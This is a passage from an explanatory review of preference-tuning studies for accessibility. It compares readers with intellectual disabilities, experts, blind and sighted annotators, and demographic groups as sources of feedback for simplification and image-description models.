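| Pairs judged per hour in the final evaluation | 60 | 180 |

The ten participants for whom the researchers could calculate kappa had an average of 0.07. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, they made the same choice the second time in only about 53 per cent of cases, compared with 69 to 88 per cent for the experts. Participants agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. The two experts who saw the original had the highest and lowest kappa of the expert group, so seeing it had no obvious effect on consistency.

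With about 42 repeated pairs per person, a kappa near zero has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The standard deviation of the participants' scores is smaller, at 0.11, so chance alone could explain the differences between them. The participants were inconsistent as a group, but the data are weak evidence of which participants were more reliable.

### What tuning did to the models

Gao and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to each SFT model twice, once with each group's choices. They then measured each tuned model's win rate on pairs held back from training. A model wins a pair if tuning raised the probability of the text the rater chose by a larger factor than that of the text she rejected. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.50. The win rate measures whether a model has learned to rank existing sentences as the raters did, which is easier than writing sentences they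 like.

The researchers also scored the models' simplifications of 800 other sentences. For readability they used the Vienna formula, which runs from about 4 for a very simple text to 15 for a very complex one:

score = 0.2744 × (percentage of words with more than three syllables) + 0.2656 × (average words per sentence) − 1.693

A text with 20 per cent long words and ten-word sentences scores about 6.5. Cutting the long words to 12 per cent and the sentences to nine words lowers the score to 4.0. BERTScore measures how close a simplification is in meaning to a professional's version of the same sentence, with 1 as a perfect match. SARI compares which words the model and the professional kept, added and deleted, on a scale up to 100.

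| Model | Tuned on | Readability (lower is simpler) | BERTScore | SARI | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo | SFT only | 6.52 | 0.905 | 46.22 | |
| | participants' choices | 6.19 | 0.785 | 44.41 | 0.52 |
| | experts' choices | 4.03 | 0.781 | 42.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | SFT only | 5.85 | 0.887 | 45.94 | |
| | participants' choices | 5.80 | 0.876 | 46.11 | 0.51 |
| | experts' choices | 4.68 | 0.844 | 46.45 | 0.61 |
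| LeoLM | SFT only | 6.21 | 0.905 | 44.55 | |
| | participants' choices | 5.68 | 0.778 | 43.73 | 0.44 |
| | experts' choices | 4.80 | 0.834 | 44.92 | 0.61 |

Tuning on the experts' choices made all three models write much simpler text but lowered BERTScore somewhat. Tuning on the participants' choices made little difference to readability, yet BERTScore fell by about 0.12 in two of the three models as their wording moved away from the professionals'. Gao and colleagues point out that DPO can overfit to noisy preferences, which would produce this kind of drift.

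A lower BERTScore doesn't prove that a text lost information, because each sentence was compared with only one professional version, and a good simplification may be worded differently. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2026) reports that BERTScore and SARI both match people's judgements of German simplifications poorly. The drop is still a reason to check the simplifications against the originals, which the participants had no chance to do.

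The experts' data produced clearly higher win rates, but the highest possible win rate also differs between the two groups. Suppose a fraction p of raters choose the more popular text in a pair. Even a perfect model can match only p of the choices, because it gives everyone the same ranking. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so their agreement beyond chance is (2p − 1)². A group with an alpha of α therefore allows a win rate of at most 0.5 + 0.5√α. The participants' highest alpha, 0.019, gives a ceiling of about 0.57, while the experts' alphas give ceilings between 0.75 and 0.87. These figures are rough because the alphas come from a limited number of shared pairs. They suggest that two of the models tuned on participants' choices were not far below the best that any single model could have done, while the models tuned on experts' choices had much more room to improve.

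### Training on the most consistent raters

The researchers repeated the experiment with smaller sets of training pairs. When they used only the four participants with the highest intra-annotator agreement, the win rate for participants rose from 0.44 to 0.58 with LeoLM and from 0.51 to 0.61 with Llama, but fell from 0.52 to 0.51 with DiscoLeo. Using only the two experts with the highest intra-annotator agreement raised the win rate for experts to 0.68 with LeoLM and 0.64 with Llama and did not change it with DiscoLeo. Choosing the raters who agreed most with one another raised the win rate in five of the six cases, but participants gained less, at most from 0.44 to 0.49 with LeoLM. Restricting the data to pairs with equal information, or to pairs that the same model had written, sometimes raised the win rate and sometimes lowered it.

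Gao and colleagues conclude that consistent preferences matter more to DPO than these other properties of the pairs. The evidence for the participants is suggestive at best. The researchers tested each model on held-back pairs from the same raters who had supplied its training data, so the test changed along with the training. Consistent raters are easier to predict, so a model tested on their pairs would have a higher win rate even if it had learned no more. The published figures are consistent with a test of 128 pairs, which has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Luck could also explain why these four people ranked as the most consistent, so they might not rank highest again.

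Dropping raters who answer inconsistently could tune the model to the group's most able readers, even though it is meant to serve the whole group. People who find the task hardest are the most likely to give inconsistent answers, and they may also be the people who most need simple text.

### Whether raters preferred the tuned models' writing

A more direct test is to ask people whether they prefer the tuned model's text or that of the SFT model it started as. Gao and colleagues call the share of choices favoring the tuned model its DPO supremacy score. One of the people who had formed the original pairs put together 50 new ones for each of the six tuned models, without knowing which model had written which text. This person rejected poor simplifications and used only sentences for which all six models had an acceptable pair, so the test leaves out the models' worst writing.

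The four participants with the highest intra-annotator agreement judged the models tuned on participants' choices, and all four experts judged the models tuned on experts' choices.

| Model tuned on the group's own choices | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo, participants | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Llama, participants | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| LeoLM, participants | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
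| DiscoLeo, experts | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama, experts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LeoLM, experts | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

For each model, the researchers took the majority verdict on every pair, broke ties at random and tested whether the tuned model had won more often than chance would explain. No model tuned on participants' choices passed. Of those tuned on experts' choices, DiscoLeo passed, and LeoLM passed only when the researchers excluded the second expert, whom they treated as an outlier.

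That exclusion is hard to justify. The second expert had the highest intra-annotator agreement in the study and was one of the two who could see the original sentences. This expert preferred the SFT version of all three models, possibly because the tuned versions had lost content. The fourth expert also saw the originals but preferred the tuned versions, so we can't tell from this study whether that was the reason. But DiscoLeo's version, which the experts liked best overall, had the lowest SARI of the nine models and nearly the lowest BERTScore.

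Fifty pairs are enough to detect a strong preference, but too few to reliably detect a mild one. For a single rater, any score from 0.36 to 0.64 is compatible with having no preference, and eleven of the participants' twelve scores fall in that range. The group test required the tuned model to win at least 32 of its 50 pairs. If participants had truly favoured it in 60 per cent of pairs, the test would have missed this about two times in three. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that tuning had no benefit.

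The scores give some reason to suspect that tuning did harm. The four participants together chose the tuned text in about 44 per cent of 600 judgements. A figure that low would be unlikely to arise by chance if the judgements were independent, but they were not, because the same four people judged the same sentences. Four people chosen for their consistency also can't represent the other eleven, let alone German speakers with intellectual disabilities in general. The models had also learned from eight less consistent participants who took no part in the final test.

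### Whether experts' choices can stand in for readers' choices

Experts' ratings are easier to collect than participants' ratings, and in this study they changed the models more. Developers could save a lot of effort if models tuned on experts' choices also suited the readers. Gao and colleagues tested the models tuned on all the experts' choices on pairs that the four most consistent participants had judged. The win rates fluctuated around 0.50 as training progressed, so learning the experts' preferences did not help the models predict the participants' choices.

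The score of 0.50 may mean that experts and readers want different things. The experts may have been rewarding features that they had learned to value in Leichte Sprache but that made no difference to these readers. A model would also score 0.50 if the participants' choices were almost impossible to predict. As a rough comparison, the models tuned on those four participants' own choices reached 0.51, 0.58 and 0.61, so the choices were probably predictable, but only slightly. The result counts against using experts as substitutes for readers, but it does not show that the two groups have opposing preferences.

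In the final test, participants did not see text from the models tuned on experts' choices, nor did experts see text from the models tuned on participants' choices. These comparisons would matter most to a developer. The text from the experts' version of DiscoLeo was much simpler by the Vienna formula, and participants might have found it easier to understand, even though the model could not predict which of two similar sentences they would choose.

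### Why the participants' choices held so little information

Some participants seem to have favoured one side of the screen. One did so overwhelmingly, and the researchers excluded that person's data and two others' from the training. In the remaining data, participants still chose the right-hand text 63 per cent of the time. If every choice was either a considered judgement or an automatic press of the right-hand button, about 27 per cent of choices were automatic. Had all the others been perfectly consistent, the average kappa would have been about 0.54, far above the actual 0.07. The true share of automatic choices may be higher, because left-hand and right-hand habits partly cancel out in an average. Even so, a bias of the size visible in the data explains only part of the inconsistency.

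The pairs were probably part of the problem. Participants sometimes struggled because the two texts were very similar or suited them equally well, and a forced choice between equally good texts is more or less random. Such ties were more likely because the pairs included only good simplifications. This also excluded comparisons between an easy sentence and a hard one, which participants might have found simplest to judge. The experts chose with fair to good consistency on pairs from the same collection, so the texts did differ in ways that a trained reader could recognise.

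The task was also demanding. A participant had to read two sentences, remember how each had felt, compare them and press the right button, dozens of times in a session. Some said they had trouble understanding what to do. The four participants in the final evaluation took about a minute per pair, which does not suggest that they were rushing. At that speed, judging all 3,009 pairs once would take about 50 hours of participants' time, not counting breaks.

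Gao and colleagues also suggest that participants may have had more diverse preferences than the experts. People with intellectual disabilities do differ widely in how they read. But if the participants had held firm, differing preferences, each would have agreed with herself much more than with the others, and they agreed with themselves hardly more than with one another. There may be real differences, but we can't identify them from this data, and the low inter-annotator agreement doesn't prove they exist.

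The participants' disabilities alone may not explain their poor agreement. *Results of Crowdsourcing Human Evaluation of Synthetic Simplification* describes nearly 25,000 judgements of Dutch simplifications by 384 members of a general crowd, who also agreed poorly with one another. They found the simplified text clearer than the original in about 80 per cent of cases, although linguistic measures did not show it to be simpler.

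### Feeling that a text is easy and understanding it

Participants in the HF4ATS study were asked which text they understood better, but people can only report how well they feel they have understood. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) compared that feeling with a test of comprehension. The study included 18 people from an Austrian educational programme for people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without such disabilities. Each person read twelve German texts of 100 to 600 words on a tablet. Some were originals, some were professional simplifications, and some were simplifications by mBART, a translation-style model that is older and weaker than the models in HF4ATS. After each text, the reader rated its difficulty on a five-point scale and answered four multiple-choice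 questions, with the text still available.

Readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5 per cent of the questions correctly, well above the 25 per cent that guessing would produce, and readers without disabilities answered 92.8 per cent correctly. As expected, the readers with intellectual disabilities scored highest on the professionals' versions and lowest on the originals, though the differences were modest. They rated the professionals' versions and the originals as almost equally difficult, while readers without disabilities rated the professionals' versions as clearly easier.

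Readers with intellectual disabilities tended to rate the automatically simplified texts as slightly easier than the originals, the largest improvement that any measure showed for this group. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the automatic texts may have looked like the simplified texts these readers already knew. A model tuned on such ratings could learn to imitate that look without making its texts easier to understand.

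Säuberli and colleagues conclude that difficulty ratings were their least reliable measure for this group. One explanation they offer is that readers may have had different ideas of what counts as difficult, since they were given no common standard. Another is that some stopped reading, which is clear from recorded speeds of thousands of words per minute. Someone who skips a text can still give it a normal-looking rating, but their answers to questions about it will be no better than guesses.

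This conclusion assumes that the professionals' versions were easier and that a good measure would show it. But those versions may not have felt easier to readers, in which case the ratings were accurate. Either way, how easy a text felt was a poor guide to how well people understood it. Choosing between two sentences is a different task from rating a long text, and it doesn't require a common standard, because each person makes their own comparison. But it doesn't solve the problem of readers who stop reading.

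The study also shows that automatic simplification can remove information without the reader knowing. The researchers wrote 48 questions that readers could answer from the original texts, but the automatic versions no longer contained the answers to nine of them. The researchers left out these nine when they scored the automatic texts, so the comprehension results understate how much readers of those texts would miss.

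### Other ways to collect the judgements

Gao and colleagues propose replacing comparisons with judgements of one sentence at a time, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. A rater marks each simplification as desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, KTO measures how much tuning has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. DPO compares this change with the change for the rejected answer, while KTO compares it with a baseline that reflects how far the whole model has drifted. Training pushes desirable answers above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. The developer can also give undesirable answers more weight, since people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

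Judging one sentence at a time instead of comparing two would halve the reading and leave no left or right side to favour. Participants could also approve two good simplifications or reject two bad ones, which a forced choice doesn't allow. But participants who habitually press the right-hand button might habitually say yes instead. Their answers might also be unreliable, as were the ratings of single texts in the study by Säuberli and colleagues. A yes-or-no judgement of a short sentence may be easier to give than a five-point rating of a long text, but this would need testing.

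Gao and colleagues suggest starting with their existing data by splitting each pair and labelling the chosen text desirable and the rejected one undesirable. This would require no further work from participants, but it would keep the noise in the original data. If both texts had suited a participant, one would still be labelled undesirable. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run it with readers with intellectual disabilities.

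Another option is to make the comparisons easier. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, trained simplification models for second-language learners. Four language models each wrote a version of a text, and a separate step picked the best and worst of the four. This gives a wider contrast than two approved sentences from the same model. Wu and colleagues also used a variant of preference tuning that penalises a rejected text less when it is only slightly worse than the chosen one, which might help with the near-ties that the HF4ATS participants found difficult.

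Wu and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it written rules and the original text. When it compared whole documents, the tuned models deleted less. For news articles rewritten for learners, deletions fell from 65 to 43 per cent of one model's edits, compared with 47 per cent in the versions by human experts. So preference tuning need not remove content, at least when the judge can check what is missing. But no learners rated the texts, so the models meant to help them learned from whoever wrote the rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the educational benefit still needs testing in real classrooms.

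Developers could instead use comprehension as the feedback and prefer whichever version lets readers answer more questions correctly. Researchers have begun to measure comprehension for newer systems, as in *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German* (2026), which combines it with quality ratings and the effort editors need to correct the text. Training a model on comprehension would take far more readers than training it on button presses. Someone who has answered questions about one version already knows what the other says, so different people have to read each one. Their reading skills vary so much that a fair comparison needs several readers per version. The questions must also come from the original text, or a simplification could score well by leaving out whatever is hard to understand.

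## Image descriptions for blind and low-vision people, judged by sighted annotators

In the German study, readers with intellectual disabilities judged sentences without seeing the originals. Blind people who rate image descriptions have a similar problem, because they can't compare a description with the picture. Researchers who build models for people who are blind or have low vision (impaired sight that glasses can't correct) have therefore asked sighted people to do much of the rating.

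The models are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. A user might photograph a street, ask how to reach a particular shop and have the answer read aloud.

### What blind and low-vision people contributed to VL-GuideData

*Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of such requests and answers called VL-GuideData (Eye4All in parts of the paper). Eight blind and low-vision people took part. Seven were men, seven were aged between 48 and 55, and three were totally blind. All eight already knew AI tools such as Seeing AI or ChatGPT, so they may not represent people new to such tools.

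Six participants rated models' answers in face-to-face interviews. They judged whether each answer gave enough information, whether it was concise, whether it asked for actions they couldn't perform, and its "afraidness", presumably how frightening it would be to follow. They also gave an overall score. Two of the six and two new participants then rated more answers online, using screen readers. For this second round, the researchers paired answers from small open models with versions that GPT-4o mini had improved.

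### How their feedback became instructions for sighted people

Kim and colleagues used these ratings to design the answers that sighted people would judge. The clearest change was in format. Early answers mixed directions and warnings in running prose, while later ones had three parts: a short description of the scene, the main obstacles and numbered steps. The answers gave directions as clock positions, with 12 o'clock straight ahead, and distances in metres or steps. The researchers allowed only positions from 9 to 3 o'clock, because an ordinary photograph doesn't show what is behind the camera.

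They also wrote a guide for the sighted raters that turned broad aims into scales. For direction accuracy, an answer scored 5 with no errors, 4 with one error, and 3 with two. For safety, an answer could score at most 3 if it gave instructions that require sight, such as "see" or "observe". One answer in the study told a blind pedestrian to look both ways before crossing. A sighted rater who has read the guide can lower its score without knowing how blind people cross streets.

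But stand-ins will also apply a bad rule. Under the guide for checking requests, sighted annotators had to reject any that depended on colour or sound, on the grounds that blind and low-vision people find these hard to perceive. That is wrong about sound, as a blind person would probably have spotted immediately. One of the eight participants named audible pedestrian signals as his main navigation aid. A better reason to exclude sounds is that a photograph doesn't contain any.

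The sighted raters scored safety, sufficiency and conciseness, but the guide gave them no scale for fear. This may be sensible, since a person looking at a photograph at home can't say how frightening it would be to follow the directions without sight. But it also means the larger dataset has no separate measure of fear, which the researchers had thought worth raising with blind participants.

### What the sighted annotators did

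The requests were simulated, and none came from the eight participants. GPT-4o mini wrote 8,149 requests for 1,150 images, and 24 sighted annotators decided whether a blind or low-vision person would plausibly make each one. If annotators rejected more than three requests for an image, they had to write new ones. The final set of 4,979 requests has 4,265 that the annotators approved, 74 borderline cases that the researchers accepted, 578 that the annotators wrote and 62 that the researchers wrote.

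Next, 25 sighted people each scored 100 answers on seven criteria: direction, distance, safety, sufficiency, conciseness, freedom from invented or repetitive content, and overall quality. They also corrected the answers. The researchers treated each corrected answer as preferred and the model's original as rejected if it had scored below 2.5 out of 5. These preference pairs therefore reflect what sighted people thought a blind person should hear, since no blind or low-vision people chose between the two versions.

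The size of this dataset is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report 2,112 samples with two or three ratings each, but 25 people scoring 100 answers each produce only 2,500 ratings, enough for about 1,000 answers with two or three ratings each.

The raters found many errors in directions and distances, yet they judged most answers "entirely safe and actionable". A wrong direction can lead a blind person into traffic, so the raters seem to have judged safety by the kinds of action an answer recommended. One answer that the paper presents as an improvement contains the instruction "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although 10 o'clock is to the left. A blind user could have noticed that contradiction without seeing the photograph.

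The sighted raters' overall scores correlated strongly (0.85) with their scores for sufficiency, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. Elsewhere they report a correlation of 0.33 between the same two criteria, alongside a figure for "nonactionability", which appears only in the blind and low-vision participants' questionnaire. If the lower figure describes those participants' ratings, their overall judgement was much less closely related to the amount of information than the sighted raters' was.

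### How the preference predictor learned

Kim and colleagues trained a model in two stages to score answers automatically, as a reward model does. In the first stage, they added a layer to an existing vision-language model so that it produced a single score, then trained it to reduce the squared difference between its scores and people's ratings. The ratings came from two public datasets about image captions and computer-generated pictures, neither of which concerns blind users.

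In the second stage, they froze that model and used its internal representation of each image and text, a long list of numbers z, to predict separate scores for each criterion:

predicted scores = Wz + b

Training chooses the weights W and constants b to minimise the following sum over the training examples:

Σ ‖y − Wz − b‖² + α‖W‖²

Here y is the list of scores to imitate, and the last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. For the navigation answers, GPT-4o mini supplied y by scoring about 1,000 training examples on criteria like those in the sighted raters' guide. The researchers used the human ratings for testing.

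| Part of the dataset | Who made the judgements | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 24 sighted people, checking GPT-4o mini's suggestions | Prompts for the models |
| Ratings from the target group | 8 blind and low-vision people | Designing the answers, then testing |
| Scores on seven criteria | 25 sighted people | Testing |
| Preference pairs | Sighted people who corrected answers | Testing |
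| Training scores | GPT-4o mini | Training the predictor |

The blind and low-vision participants influenced the predictor only indirectly. They informed the researchers' choice of format and criteria, and GPT-4o mini applied similar criteria to the training examples.

### How well it matched blind and low-vision people's ratings

Kim and colleagues report agreement with the eight participants' ratings only for a smaller predictor, which they built from BLIP, an existing image-text model. They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that the predictor and the person rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

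The predictor scored 0.103, which means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 55 per cent of pairs as the participants did. Guessing would give 50 per cent. It scored 0.517 on a standard set of rated photo captions. Several other automatic measures did well on general captions but scored slightly below zero on the participants' ratings.

The researchers tuned BLIP to prefer structured answers, using 11,200 pairs that each contained an unstructured answer and a structured one. This raised its score by only 0.002, from 0.101. If the structured format captured what the participants wanted, the tuning should have improved the match by more. Perhaps the participants cared more about an answer's content than its format. They may also have disagreed with one another, in which case no single ranking could have matched them well.

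Kim and colleagues blame the small amount of data from blind and low-vision users. They also found that models misinterpreted clock positions, apparently treating the photograph as a clock face instead of placing the user at the centre of the clock. The main predictor didn't reproduce the sighted raters' judgements very accurately either. Its best version sorted answers into high and low scores correctly 52 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent for a rival model.

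### Why the researchers used stand-ins

Kim and colleagues asked sighted people to check whether an answer matched the photograph and whether it covered hazards in the scene that blind and low-vision (BLV) users "might otherwise miss". Both checks require seeing the photograph, which is a good reason to use sighted raters for them, but it doesn't explain why those raters should also decide whether an answer is concise enough or "very useful for BLV users", the top score on the overall scale.

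Another reason is that the target group is small. Merchant, Anwar and colleagues (2024) say in *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* that blind and low-vision participants are difficult to recruit at scale, and they found only four for their own study. Payment was not the main obstacle in the VL-GuideData study, whose participants earned about $34 per session, or roughly $340 for all ten individual sessions. They provided 10 to 15 hours of work, compared with 50 to 75 hours from the 25 sighted raters.

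### Sightation: judging diagrams instead of describing them

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave sighted people a narrower job, working with diagrams, which blind students need to understand when they appear in teaching materials. Many vision-language models learn to write captions, which are usually written for readers who can see the picture. One of their examples is a caption about Cavendish bananas being the main commercial variety, from which a blind reader learns nothing about what the picture shows.

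Asking sighted people to write full descriptions would not necessarily solve this. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that their sighted writers had no training in communicating with blind people, and that the instructions may have been unsuitable. Kang and colleagues instead had a vision-language model write the descriptions in several passes, using intermediate guidance to shape the final text, and sighted people then assessed the results. They worked with more than 30 sighted annotators and two schools for the blind.

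The collection contains 137,000 samples covering about 5,000 diagrams. Developers can use it to train models to write descriptions, choose between them, find the diagram that matches a description, and answer questions or reason about diagrams. Kang and colleagues report that it shows potential for fine-tuning models on several of these tasks.

They also report that the sighted assessments proved useful to professional educators who are blind or have low vision themselves and teach visually impaired students. This is stronger support than agreement among sighted raters would be, because the educators know what it is like to read a description without seeing the diagram and what students need from it. But they are also experienced readers, so a description that suits them may be too dense for a beginner. Testing what students learn from the descriptions would help settle this.

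Sightation's preferences are also hard to predict from general data. Kim and colleagues tested eight automatic predictors on its pairs of diagram descriptions, including four versions of their own, and none identified the preferred description more than 53.1 per cent of the time. Measures of how well a text matches an image are evidently poor predictors of which description these judges would prefer.

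### Four people checking a low-vision model

People with low vision may see part of a scene and miss what matters most, so the order in which a description mentions objects is important. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Where It Counts*, trained a model to mention the most important objects first. They used QAGNet, a program trained on records of where people look in pictures, to rank the objects in each of about 18,000 images. Another model then wrote captions that mentioned the objects in that order.

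Liang and colleagues acknowledge that sighted people may ignore obstacles on the ground that could trip someone with a visual impairment. A ranking based on where sighted people look could miss those obstacles. The caption for one of the kitchen scenes describes two cats as the most prominent elements, which may be true of the photograph but is not obviously what someone would need to know to use the kitchen.

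To check the rankings, the researchers recruited four men with low vision, aged 38 to 73, who could still make out details in images. Each saw 30 images and ranked the three objects he considered most important. Across the 120 images, the kappa between their choices and the automatic rankings was 0.70, which is good agreement by a common convention.

This is encouraging, but no two men judged the same image, so the study can't show whether they agreed with one another. Each image came with a description by GPT-5 and a list of objects to choose from. If GPT-5 tended to mention the most eye-catching objects first, those who relied on its description would have moved closer to QAGNet's ranking. The list may also have left out objects that participants would have named unprompted.

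The result does suggest that the rankings were not wildly different from what these four men considered important. It is much weaker evidence about low-vision people in general, since 120 images can't make up for having only four participants, and it is no evidence about blind people who can't see the images at all. With the same number of judgements, the researchers could have shown all four men the same 30 images without GPT-5's descriptions, then compared how closely the men agreed with one another and with the rankings.

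A pilot with two participants tested the model in smart glasses. Their choices of the three most important objects agreed with those in the spoken descriptions (kappa = 0.62). Neither check measured whether people found their way more easily when they heard objects in this order.

### When blind and sighted people rate the same kind of description

Merchant and colleagues collected ratings from both groups. They chose 48 images from VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind people, and gave each a goal, such as finding the television remote. They then obtained four instructions for each image. A sighted person wrote one, and another followed a fixed template, as in "The microwave is at the top left." GPT-4 wrote the third from a text summary of the objects that other programs had detected, and GPT-4 Vision wrote the fourth from the image itself.

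Eight sighted people rated the instructions from 1 to 7 for correctness and for how useful they would be to a blind or low-vision person. Three blind people and one person with low vision rated only usefulness, because many of them couldn't compare an instruction with the scene.

| Source of instruction | Correctness, sighted raters | Usefulness, sighted raters | Usefulness, blind and low-vision raters |
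|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.85 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4 with detected objects | 4.73 | 4.24 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 4.75 | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Sighted person | 5.46 | 4.73 | 4.03 |

Both groups found the templates nearly useless, so sighted people could recognise a very poor instruction. But sighted raters liked the human-written instructions best, while blind and low-vision raters preferred GPT-4 Vision's.

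This reversal could easily be due to chance. Individual ratings varied by about 1.8 points around their averages, so if each group gave 48 ratings per method, the difference between the top two methods has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points. That is about as large as the difference among blind and low-vision raters and larger than the difference among sighted raters. The groups may also have been judging different things. Sighted raters could see that the instructions written by people were more accurate, which may have made them seem more useful, while blind and low-vision raters had to assume that every instruction was correct.

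The interviews show more clearly what sighted writers and models overlook. Participants had no use for "it's near the big sign", or for being told that a bench was to the right of a sign, since they couldn't see the sign. But they liked being told that a sponge was in the bottom right of the basin, because they could find the basin by touch. All three descriptions may be accurate, and a sighted rater might consider them equally precise.

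Participants also disliked exact distances in feet, because the system couldn't tell them when they had walked far enough. They preferred instructions like "walk until you reach the corner", but VL-GuideData's instructions required distances in steps or metres. Counting steps may be easier than estimating feet, and each study involved only a few people. But a rule that suits one small group may not suit another, and sighted annotators who follow the rule won't discover the problem.

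Larger evaluations often replace human raters with reference-based metrics, which score a description by comparing it with one or more written by people. *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences* (2024) found that these metrics match sighted people's ratings better than those of blind and low-vision people. The length of the description, the context in which the image appears and the number of reference descriptions all seem to contribute. For example, a metric that compares descriptions with short captions may penalise the extra detail that someone who can't see the image needs. A developer who chose models by such a metric would favour sighted people's preferences even if no human raters were involved.

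### Which judgements sighted people can supply

Sighted people can judge anything that depends on comparing a description with the image. They can tell whether the door is on the left, whether the description invents an object, and whether it omits a visible step or an approaching car. With clear instructions from blind and low-vision people, they can also mark specific faults, such as a direction that relies on colour.

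Sighted annotators can't reliably judge whether a description is useful to a blind or low-vision person, including how much detail is enough, which landmarks the person can find by touch or sound, what to mention first, and whether the tone is acceptable. One participant in Merchant and colleagues' study found some of the models' instructions wordy or condescending, which accuracy checks wouldn't have revealed. Sighted annotators can find an error, but they may not know how much it matters to someone navigating with a cane.

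Developers could therefore have sighted raters correct or remove inaccurate descriptions first, then have blind and low-vision raters choose among the rest. This would keep blind and low-vision raters from preferring a description that sounds helpful but is wrong, and would save their limited time for questions only they can answer. The sighted raters should remove only errors, so that the descriptions still have the real differences in length, order and detail that the German sentence pairs often lacked.

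## Models tuned separately on the ratings of different demographic groups

When men and women, or liberals and conservatives, rate the same answer differently, the difference is more likely to reflect their values than it would be with blind and sighted raters, who can disagree simply because only the sighted raters can see a photograph. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether such differences carry over into a tuned model. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, tuned separate copies of seven language models on different groups' ratings, and compared the results. They also varied the rating scale and how they merged conflicting ratings.

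### One pool of answers

The researchers took prompts about gender from existing collections of hostile, biased or harmful requests. They had Wizard-Vicuna 7B, a model without safety training, write the answers because they wanted some to be offensive. They either told the model to answer as an empathetic person, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality, or gave it no such instruction. This produced 37,884 prompt-answer pairs, from which the researchers selected 1,761 for people to rate. German raters read these in translation.

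Each participant rated five answers, marking on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotypically biased. Emotional awareness meant that the model correctly identified and considered the user's emotions. About three people rated each answer. The researchers removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks or rushing.

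Each participant in Ali and colleagues' study saw only five answers, drawn at random from the pool, although the paper describes all participants as viewing the same set. Differences in which answers people saw even out over thousands of ratings, but they matter more for small groups. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, so an equal number of ratings from White participants would have covered mostly different answers. Some of the difference between two tuned models could therefore come from which answers each group saw.

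### How the groups' ratings differed

To compare groups, the researchers merged the five points of the scale into disagree, neutral and agree, then fitted a model of this form:

log( P(rating above k) / P(rating at or below k) ) = group effects + rater effect + context effect − threshold for k

Here k is "disagree" or "neutral". The context is apparently the instruction behind the answer, such as to be empathetic. The group effects cover country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, so the effect of being a man, for example, is the difference between men and women who are alike in the other respects.

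The effect of being a man on toxicity ratings was −0.197, which gives an odds ratio of e^(−0.197) = 0.82. This means men had 18 per cent lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, though the paper's abstract incorrectly says that they rated answers "18% less toxic". Odds, P/(1 − P), usually change by a larger percentage than the probability P. The last column below illustrates each odds ratio by assuming that the comparison group agreed with a statement 30 per cent of the time.

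| Raters | Comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | Rate of agreement, against 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 26% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 25% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 35% |
| Black | White | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 40% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 38% |
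| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 20% |

These differences are real but modest. The abstract also reports that conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness were 27.9 per cent higher, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The figure for emotional awareness is 27.1 per cent.

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any quality. The researchers tested 70 differences across the five qualities, and seven passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, compared with the three or four expected by chance alone. They chose one of their tuning experiments based on the weakest of the seven, the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness (p = 0.01).

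Individual raters also disagreed, giving the same answer different scores in 85 per cent of cases, although this counts a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement. Participants also saw the qualities as overlapping, and rated about a fifth of the answers they considered emotionally aware as toxic and a third as stereotypically biased.

### What separate tuning changed

Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all without the usual safety restrictions. For each comparison, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. Each training pair consisted of a higher-rated answer, treated as chosen, and a lower-rated one, treated as rejected. Because each person had seen only five answers, the two ratings would usually have come from different people. A pair could therefore reflect one person rating more generously than the other, as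 well as the quality of the answers.

GPT-4o mini then rated each of the tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether it showed emotional awareness. The researchers averaged the differences across the seven models, weighting each model by 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the uncertainty in that model's result and τ² is the variation between models. This gives more weight to more precise results.

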